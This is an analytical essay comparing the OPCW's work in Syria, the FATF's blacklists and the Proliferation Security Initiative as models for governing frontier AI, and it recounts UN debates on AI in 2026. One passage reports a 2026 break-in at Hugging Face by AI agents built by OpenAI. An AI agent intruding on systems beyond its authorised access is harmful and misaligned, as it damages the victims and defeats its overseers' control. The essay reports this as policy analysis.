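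- The first cargo left the port of Latakia on 7 January 2014, after Syria had missed a deadline of 31 December for the most dangerous chemicals. The last left on 23 June. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals, and British, Chinese and Russian warships helped to escort them.
- An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, took on about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at an Italian port and neutralised it at sea by the middle of August 2014.
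- Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with the other chemicals and with the waste from the ship. They finished in January 2016.

The *Cape Ray* was needed because no country would allow the most dangerous chemicals to be destroyed on its soil. Albania considered doing so in November 2013 but refused after street protests. Even with a unanimous mandate, the coalition had trouble finding members to do the least popular part of the work. It solved the problem because one rich member had a ship it could convert.

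Destroying the production sites took longer. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 25 of the 27 declared facilities by October 2017, according to Sputnik's *OPCW Verifies 25 of 27 Chemical Weapons Facilities Destroyed in Syria* (2017). They later confirmed that the other two had been destroyed.

### How the coalition broke

Chlorine attacks on rebel-held villages began in April 2014, while ships were still collecting Syria's declared stocks. Chlorine has ordinary uses, such as treating water, so Syria did not have to declare its industrial supplies. The convention still bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that an attack had taken place, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

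In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over two years its investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 80 people. They blamed the Islamic State group, which then held much of eastern Syria, for two attacks with mustard agent.

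By then the Council could no longer act on such findings. In February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syrian officials and companies linked to the chlorine attacks. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase without the Council's authorisation. On 24 October Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, two days before they were due to report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia reasonably argued that the Council should read the report first, but after reading it, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November, and the investigation ended.

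Russia complained that the investigators had never visited the crater in rebel-held Khan Shaykhun, and that they had relied on samples whose handling they could not trace from the start. These were real weaknesses, but the investigators answered that the sarin contained the same chemical markers as the stock Syria had given up in 2014, and that samples supplied by the Syrian government had also tested positive. Rebels would have found this chemical evidence much harder to fake than a crater.

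Two changes explain this better than fading attention, which explains little because each new attack brought the subject back to the Council. Russia had sent its air force to fight for Assad in September 2015, so a finding against Syrian pilots had become a finding against its partners in the war. The coalition's members had agreed in 2013 to remove the weapons but had avoided the question of whether to punish the Syrian government for using them, and they now had to face it.

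### Naming the attacker without the Council

In June 2018, two months after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, Britain proposed that the OPCW should identify attackers itself. Under the convention, the Conference should seek consensus on matters of substance, but if that fails it can decide them by two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, and the Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to investigate cases on which the earlier body had not reported.

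The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah, a town near Hama, in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in those attacks and everything else it still had, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW, the first time a member had received this penalty. France proposed the motion on behalf of 46 countries, according to the Oman Observer, and 34 states abstained, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

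| Date | Body and decision | For–against | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Security Council orders disarmament | 15–0 | For |
| August 2015 | Security Council creates joint investigation | 15–0 | For |
| February 2017 | Security Council fails to impose penalties | 9–3 | Vetoed |
| October 2017 | Security Council fails to renew investigation | 11–2 | Vetoed |
| June 2018 | OPCW Conference takes over naming attackers | 82–24 | Against |
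| July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council sets 90-day deadline | 29–3 | Against |
| April 2021 | OPCW Conference suspends Syria's rights | 87–15 | Against |

Russia objected that the 2018 decision was unlawful. It argued that the convention's parties had created a technical body to verify declarations and destruction, and that only the Security Council could assign responsibility for a threat to the peace. In Russia's view, giving the OPCW this new power therefore amounted to amending the convention. A single opposing vote is enough to defeat an amendment, so this reading would have given Russia a veto at the OPCW as well as in the Security Council.

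Supporters of the decision replied that the convention already gives the Conference power to review compliance and to act on any matter within its scope. Its annex on verification also requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Supporters added that the team would only report facts and could not convict anyone or order states to do anything, so the Security Council kept all its powers.

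The reply fits the text better, because an organisation that may decide whether a member has complied can hardly do so without finding out whether that member used the weapons it promised not to have. But Russia had a point about consent. The 82 states that voted in favour in 2018 and the 87 that did so in 2021 were each less than half of the OPCW's 193 members, and many of the states that did not vote with the majority were not friends of Syria. They may have disliked having to choose, or doubted that a technical body should do this work.

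Taking over the Council's task made the OPCW more effective at establishing facts. By early 2024 the team had issued four reports, in which it blamed the Syrian government for five attacks and the Islamic State group for one. It also passes evidence to a UN body that the General Assembly created in 2016 to help prosecutors. But the OPCW could not take over the Council's power to coerce. Losing its vote at the OPCW mattered little to a government fighting for survival, and Assad's officials never met the conditions for getting it back. Reports of new chemical attacks became rare after 2018, but by then the government had retaken most rebel areas, and the United States had bombed it a second time, together with Britain and France, in response to the attack on Douma. The team's reports may also have helped reduce attacks, but there is no good way to tell.

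The loss of consensus is easier to see, though the 2018 decision did not cause all of it. The OPCW's members had usually agreed its budget without a vote, but in November 2018 they had to vote on one that included money for the new team, and it passed by 99 to 27. Russia and the Western powers would have quarrelled in The Hague anyway, over Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England that March. The OPCW's ordinary work continued despite the quarrel, and inspectors went on verifying the destruction of other countries' stocks until the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapons in July 2023.

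The founders of an AI inspectorate could avoid Russia's legal objection if the treaty itself gave the inspectorate the power to investigate incidents and name those responsible. But some of the states they most need might then refuse to sign, as happened with the Baruch Plan.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors back. This gave the inspectors an unusual chance to check the OPCW's earlier judgement that Syria's declaration was incomplete, which Syria and Russia had denied for years.

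Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported over 100 other suspected sites, of which inspectors had visited more than 20 by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026), the American deputy ambassador to the UN described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty. Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* (2026) reported that in June the government amended the 2013 declaration to add a chemical facility, a nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites.

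The 2013–14 operation eliminated nearly all the chemical weapons Syria declared but missed those it hid. Inspectors had the right to enter any site, but they had to know where to look, and the Syrian government controlled the roads and the witnesses. Their main evidence that Syria had kept some weapons was that it used them. An AI inspectorate that relied on governments to list their own data centres would have the same weakness, and a hidden model might leave no such evidence until it did harm.

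Inspectors handled the munitions themselves, so the findings don't rest only on the word of a new government with an interest in blaming the old one. In September 2026, Russia's ambassador still told the Security Council that he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings and accused the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Russia's position is harder to defend now that Syria itself has declared some of the weapons.

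The work is far from finished. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. Syria says Israeli air strikes have at times stopped the work completely. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them, and the Syrian army is investigating. By November Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (2026).

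The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 suspension had required Syria to first complete everything demanded of it in 2020, which it had not done. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 gaps the Secretariat had identified in Syria's declaration were still open. The Conference had dealt with this in November 2025 by letting the Executive Council restore the rights in view of "any progress made". The Conference added, in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), that the decision set no precedent. The Executive Council had attached the same disclaimer to its timetable in 2013.

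Relaxing the condition was probably sensible, since Syria's new leaders were cooperating and had inherited the breach. Their cooperation resulted from the change of government, not from the penalty. But once the OPCW's members had a reason to lift the penalty, no single state could veto the decision, whereas one could veto lifting the penalties on Iran.

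## Clubs that acted first and were endorsed later

The inspectors in Iran and Syria worked under treaties that nearly every state had joined. In two other regimes, neither based on a treaty, a few governments agreed on rules and began acting on them, and the UN gave its approval later. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. The Proliferation Security Initiative organises searches of ships that may be carrying materials for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

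### From drug money to terrorism

The G7 created the FATF in 1989 as a temporary task force on drug money. Its founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, seven of them European (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). By 1990 it had issued forty recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2012) on matters such as how banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but members reviewed one another's progress and mostly complied. In 1996 they extended the work to the proceeds of all serious crimes, according to *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI. A 2026 opinion article in IPS Journal uses the FATF's creation to argue that governments could set up an AI body quickly if they wanted to.

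The FATF widened its mandate within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members held an emergency meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and BFSB's *FATF cracks down on terrorist financing* (2001) reports that they called on "all countries in the world" to adopt new standards. These eight special recommendations included making it a crime to finance terrorism and freezing terrorists' assets. The Security Council had already imposed similar duties in Resolution 1373, but the FATF had the reviewers and the procedure for checking whether states carried them out. It could move fast because the new task needed much the same tools as the old one, such as customer identity checks, which banks can use to look for terrorists as well as drug dealers.

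In Resolution 1617 of July 2005, the Security Council "strongly urged" all UN members to apply the FATF's standards. By then the FATF had spent five years pressing non-members to follow them.

### How a list affects a country that never joined

In 2000 the FATF reviewed 29 non-member countries and territories and blacklisted 15 of them, then added eight more a year later. *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi, 2021) describes how FATF members told their banks to scrutinise business with listed places more closely and threatened penalties as severe as cutting off all financial ties. Nearly all the listed governments gave way. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met all the FATF's demands. Nauru moved too slowly and suffered the full penalties.

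The Philippines had until the end of September 2001 to change its law. Its congress passed a bill just before the deadline, but the FATF rejected the bill before the president could sign it, and she sent it back for amendment. One senator complained, "I thought the Philippines is a Republic, not a commonwealth."

Since 2010 the FATF has relied less on open threats. A team of assessors from other countries examines a country's laws and how well they work. If the team finds serious gaps, the FATF negotiates with the government and may put the country on its grey list, which is for countries that have promised to fix their problems. Countries that don't cooperate go on a black list. The FATF updates both lists three times a year. *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reports that the FATF had asked members to take countermeasures only against Iran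 and North Korea.

Banks may supply the rest of the pressure on a grey-listed country. A large bank in New York or London that handles payments for a bank in that country has to spend more on checking them. It can charge for the checks, delay the payments or drop the customer, which bankers call de-risking. The local banks then have a reason to press their government for reform. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, points out that a listed government can't lobby the FATF to stop this, because the FATF never ordered it.

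The threat of listing is credible in Barrett's sense because FATF members lose little when they list a country. Banks bear most of the cost of the extra checks, and they have their own reason to carry them out, since regulators may fine them for missing a money launderer.

### Whether listing works

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested two links in this chain: whether listing drives banks' money away, and whether it leads governments to make terrorist financing a crime. She concluded that it does both, and that it significantly increased the number of states with such laws. In quarterly data from 2010 to 2015, listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt securities.

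That estimate rests on very few countries. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but the statistical model dropped any observation that lacked a figure for one of the control variables. Case-Ruchala and Nance found that this left 656 of 3,288 observations and only ten listed countries. Removing the controls barely changed the result for those ten, but when they ran the same test on all 47, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment. A comparison without controls can't settle what listing causes, but it suggests that the ten were unusual.

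The finding about laws could hold even if the one about banks does not. A government on the list usually has to pass certain laws to get off it, so it might pass them out of embarrassment, or fear of what banks will do, before any money leaves. The FATF also lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more laws left to pass than others. Passing a law also does not guarantee that it will be enforced. Zerden notes that Morse's book does not measure whether listing reduces money laundering or terrorist financing, and that Morse calls this a crucial subject for further study.

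Later work with more detailed data makes it more likely that listing costs countries money. Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change when the FATF publishes a decision, which helps separate the effect of listing from that of a country's existing troubles. They found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reversed when the country came off the list. Outflows changed less. They also cite a study of interbank payment messages, which found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

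Nershi studied the older blacklist by comparing each listed country with a weighted mix of similar unlisted ones. In a third of her sample, blacklisting contributed to lower GDP per head over the next decade. Poor countries were virtually unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors lost more. Such a list therefore puts the most pressure on countries that depend on international finance, and little on those with few links to foreign banks.

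All of these studies leave out governments that avoided listing by reforming in time, just as the older studies of economic sanctions left out governments that gave in to the threat alone. Such cases may account for most of the FATF's influence, but they are hard to count.

### Rules that others wrote

The countries on the first blacklist had no vote on the standards they were failing to meet. Nershi quotes a representative of Antigua, who called the FATF the "creation of a handful of rich countries", and another from the Caribbean, who spoke of "fiscal colonialism". They had good grounds for complaint. The FATF didn't clearly explain how it chose which countries to review, and it reviewed none of its own members, though by its own criteria it would have had to list Switzerland and Luxembourg. It also told the Bahamas to license all its financial institutions, though no FATF member licensed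 all of its own.

The FATF replies that almost every country now takes part through a regional body. There are nine of these, and Zerden puts the whole network at more than 200 economies. Members of a regional body commit to the FATF's standards and review one another, so a Caribbean state's assessors may include officials from its neighbours.

This answers only part of the objection. The regional bodies give smaller states a share in applying the rules, but the FATF's own members (39 in 2022) still adopt the standards and decide which countries to list. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* describes them deciding "behind closed doors" while supporters of India and Pakistan quarrel outside about Pakistan's place on the grey list. A FATF member can also nominate a non-member for review, according to GCSP, a Geneva research centre. Buchanan and Keohane's standard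 would require that outsiders can learn the reasons for a listing and challenge them. The published country reports help outsiders learn the reasons, but states without a seat have few ways to challenge them.

The FATF's treatment of its own members and their allies is more persuasive. It admitted China in 2007 and India in 2010, and it later put Turkey, a member since the early 1990s, on the grey list. Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies on that list. The great powers have fared better. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia when Ukraine asked it to.

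### The *So San* and the *BBC China*

On 9 December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped a freighter called the *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The ship flew no flag and its crew had painted over its name. The boarding party found fifteen North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The missiles were on their way to Yemen, and the United States let the ship go two days later.

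It had no legal ground to do anything else. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it. The law of the sea lets a warship board a foreign vessel without permission in a few cases, such as when the vessel is suspected of piracy, slave trading or having no nationality. That last exception covered the boarding of the *So San*. But carrying missiles is not one, and no treaty barred North Korea from selling them or Yemen from buying them. Yemen was also helping the United States against al-Qaeda, and it wanted the missiles.

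In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative with Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. That September the eleven states published a set of principles. Participants promise to search suspect ships that fly their own flag or enter their ports and waters, to consider letting others board their ships, and to share information, all within their own laws and international law. The initiative has no headquarters, budget or permanent staff, and a state joins by endorsing the principles.

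The principles did not close the gap that the *So San* had exposed. If another ship had carried the same cargo to the same buyer a year later, the participants still could not have lawfully kept the missiles. But they could coordinate their use of the powers they already had. In October 2003 American and British intelligence services learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts, so nobody had to board a foreign ship on the high seas without consent.

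American officials presented this as the initiative's great success and credited it with helping persuade Libya to give up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Both claims are doubtful. John Wolf, a former assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, later said that the seizure belonged to a separate operation against the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya had also approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, before the initiative existed. The seizure may still have sped up Libya's decision by showing how much the United States and Britain knew.

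The initiative's wider record is just as hard to judge. In 2006 a senior American official said that partners had stopped roughly two dozen shipments in a year, but governments keep most such operations secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure or tell which shipments would have been stopped without the initiative. States had already seized weapons cargoes before 2003. Defenders answer that joint exercises have taught customs officers, lawyers and navies in many countries whom to call and what their own laws allow. That seems plausible, though such benefits leave little evidence.

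More than 100 states have endorsed the principles. Russia did so in 2004 and South Korea in 2009, the day after North Korea's second nuclear test. But endorsing requires little of a state, and the number of endorsements doesn't show how many states would stop a ship when asked. China refused to join, saying that it shared the aim but doubted that such searches were lawful. It also had reason to avoid a coalition formed largely with its neighbour North Korea in mind.

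### What approval added

Most of the initiative's legal cover came piecemeal from outside it. From 2004 the United States signed boarding agreements with eleven states that register large numbers of foreign-owned ships. Under those with Liberia and Panama, which had the two largest registries, an American request to board counts as accepted if the flag state does not answer within two hours. The Security Council's first contribution was Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons materials from non-state groups, but China had the word "interdict" removed from the draft before voting for it. The Council gave firmer support in 2006 by banning North Korea from exporting missiles, which gave states legal grounds to seize a cargo like that of the *So San*.

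In 2009 the Council called on states to inspect North Korean ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. China, which had declined to endorse a more general practice designed by the United States, voted for this narrower version, which it had helped to write and could have vetoed. A country that rejects a club may therefore still support part of its work if the request comes from a body where that country has a say.

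The FATF's most important endorsement came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had staff who could carry out country reviews. According to Nershi, IMF board members from developing countries objected to the blacklist as unfair and coercive. The IMF agreed to help only if the FATF dropped the list, and the FATF stopped adding countries in 2002. The FATF gained resources and a wider reputation for fairness, but for some years it lost the tool that had worked fastest. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, which includes Brazil, China, India and other large developing economies, asked it to publish a list of high-risk countries again. The new list had broader political support than the first.

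The Security Council's approval in 2005 probably changed less, because the resolution was not binding and most of the regional bodies already existed. But it gave finance ministers a better answer to opponents at home, who could no longer say that the standards came only from a club of rich countries.

Both clubs could begin without the UN because their members controlled something that other countries needed, such as access to large banks or ports. The states that make advanced AI chips and the machines for producing them are in a similar position, and a system that certified countries as safe buyers could borrow much from the FATF. But a chip maker would have more reason than a bank to look for a way around the system, because it would lose a major customer by dropping a large country, whereas a bank loses little by dropping a small one.

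## The United Nations and frontier AI

The Security Council endorsed the Financial Action Task Force's standards sixteen years after the task force began work. Several governments want the UN involved in rules on frontier AI much sooner. Since 2001 the Council has had a way to bind every state at once, including states that would never sign a treaty, but by late 2026 its members seemed unlikely to agree to use it on AI.

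### How the Council came to make law

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII against a particular country or in a particular conflict, as it did with Iraq. Resolution 1373 names no country and has no end date. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. Its financing rules came largely from a 1999 treaty that was not yet in force, because only four states had ratified it. The Council in effect imposed much of that treaty on the states that had not joined.

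The Security Council used the same method in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. The resolution requires states to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making, acquiring or moving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. It took longer to adopt. President George W. Bush had proposed it the previous September, the permanent members negotiated for months, and dozens of states from outside the Council spoke in an open debate before the vote.

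Resolution 1540 would be the natural model for a resolution on AI. The Security Council could order each state to license the largest training runs on its territory, report serious incidents and control exports of advanced chips, and leave the details to national law. Some of this may not need a new resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to control exports of technology that could help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a government could arguably add an AI model with that ability to its control list now.

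A serious weakness of the model is that the committee of Council members that reads governments' reports on how they have carried out Resolution 1540 cannot inspect anything or impose penalties. Nearly every government has sent at least one report, but many states still lack some of the required laws. An AI resolution of the same kind would impose duties on every state without verifying compliance, unless the Council gave that task to another body.

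### Whether AI could be a threat to the peace

The Council would first have to determine under Article 39 that AI was a "threat to the peace". It has interpreted that phrase very broadly, applying it to any act of international terrorism in Resolution 1373 and to the spread of weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which no government or armed group had caused, a threat to international peace and security, but it did not impose binding duties in response.

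An attack that had already happened, such as AI agents shutting down hospitals in another country, would be the easiest case. AI help with weapons would be nearly as easy, because Resolution 1540 already covers the weapons. France used this argument in September 2026, when it told the Council that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

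The Security Council would find it much harder to act against a company training a model that neighbouring states feared but that had harmed nobody. Its 2006 order that Iran stop enriching uranium is a precedent, but enrichment is much easier to measure than the danger of an unfinished model.

Courts rarely get a chance to review the Security Council's decisions about what counts as a threat to the peace. The tribunal that the Council created for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the Council's discretion under Article 39 has limits, but it left those limits broad. In practice, the Council can treat anything as a threat to the peace if nine members agree and no permanent member votes against it. In December 2021, twelve of the fifteen members voted for a draft resolution that would have made the effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Russia vetoed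 it, arguing among other things that the subject belonged in other UN bodies. Any permanent member could make the same argument about AI.

### Objections to the Council as lawmaker

In 2004, India, Pakistan and other states objected that the UN Charter lets the Security Council deal with particular threats, not write general laws for the world. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, still voted for Resolution 1540. The Charter's text better supports the Council's defenders, because Article 41 gives examples of the measures the Council may order without limiting it to them. It is also hard to meet a threat from scattered private groups with orders to one country.

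The complaint about who makes the law is harder to answer. The Security Council's fifteen members write rules for 193 states, and five of them can veto any rule that would hurt them. They can also veto the repeal of a rule they like, as other members found with the open-ended 1990 mandate against Iraq, so a badly drafted rule can last a long time. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments used the laws it required against their political opponents. If the Council ordered states to suppress dangerous AI without defining it, some of them would probably suppress AI that helped people criticise the government.

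Rules on frontier AI would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so they would require the most change from two of the Council's most powerful members. The Council did not face this difficulty in 2001 or 2004. No permanent member wanted to defend al-Qaeda or the Khan network, and the new duties changed little for governments that already had strong police forces and export controls. The Council acted within 17 days in 2001 because its most powerful members were asking other states to change.

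### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN's AI bodies have no coercive powers. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create an expert panel and a regular forum. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 by adopting, without a vote, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report is meant to be non-prescriptive, so the Panel can tell governments that a safeguard often fails but not that they should ban models that rely on it. At the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and researchers discuss policy. A July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities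 for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. This kept the subject manageable, but armies and criminals can both use a model that finds flaws in computer networks.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with two abstentions and only Paraguay on its side. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Less than two years earlier, the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, but its policy changed with its president. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose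 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes a similar reversal on a resolution about military AI, which the United States supported in 2024 and opposed when it next came to a vote, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and produced a summary by its two chairs, not a decision. Its clearest achievement was attendance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, after which the chairs are to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". These talks are the only step in the schedule that requires governments to agree, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*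 describes them as the most significant late change to the resolution.

The Panel worked faster than its annual reporting schedule required. In September 2026 it issued a brief on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and misalignment (when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend). The brief covers that summer's break-in at the software company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had built, so a government without its own AI experts could get an account of the incident from a source other than the companies involved. But the Panel's job is to assess existing research. It has no inspectors and could not require OpenAI to hand over records.

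### A call without the permanent members

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal, available in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They say companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also say UN members should "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

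That last request is cautious. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution, but did not say that the UN should run it or that the Security Council should back it. The institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing methods for national agencies to use. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, and the text includes no penalties. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures from governments that would disagree on all these points.

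Twenty-two people had signed by that day, on behalf of twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands also signed, which matters because a Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had signed, and nor had India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil. Of the countries that had signed, only Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had seats on the Council. The text remained open to other leaders, so those who had not yet signed were not necessarily opposed.

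### The Council meeting of 23 September

Two days later France chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025.

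The Council heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two chairs, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments could warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

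Replying for the United States, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as A News reported, and that each country should regulate for its own people. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he added, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and he told the Council to help countries build their own expertise instead of designing a global regulatory scheme. His position left room for cooperation on particular dangers, and that same week the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. But he rejected a body above governments, which is roughly what a binding Council resolution would create.

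China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and forming an "us-versus-them clique", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China has supported talks at the UN about an international institution for AI since 2023. It argues that a group led by the United States would write rules to suit American companies, whereas every state has a voice at the UN. The argument is reasonable, and also convenient for China, which can expect more support in the General Assembly than in any group of rich democracies. Supporting UN talks also commits China to much less than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would.

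The other permanent members differed too. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. Britain stressed governments' duty to make AI companies safe and transparent. Russia said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any international dialogue should rest on consensus. A consensus requirement would let any state, including Russia, block a rule even in a body without a veto.

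### Barbados and the Second Committee

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, asked UN members to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He spoke of national systems that would be compatible with one another, and did not want a single set of world rules.

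The appeal is not binding. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The closing declaration also named no donors for the fund Guterres proposed to help poorer countries, which is meant to start with about $3 billion. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, a UN official told the summit that rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six.

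The next day the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN's count in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, China and India voted for it.

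Most of the text concerned development. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it covered a central coordinating role for the UN, the transfer of technology to poorer countries, cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over data and networks on its territory. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states were resisting help for developing countries and did not want to discuss how few companies and countries controlled the technology.

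The opponents gave other reasons. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before governments had properly discussed it. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, and an early version had indeed given open-source software a good deal of attention. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Some states between the two camps were also uneasy. Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the two bodies' existing mandates, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue.

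Norway, Canada and Australia, whose leaders had just called for a new international institution, therefore voted against a text that affirmed the UN's central role. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because the vote was partly about Russia, which many opponents would not trust to draft such a text, and partly about whether an AI text should deal first with danger or with unequal access. But fifteen months after creating the two bodies without a vote, the Assembly split over a resolution supporting them.

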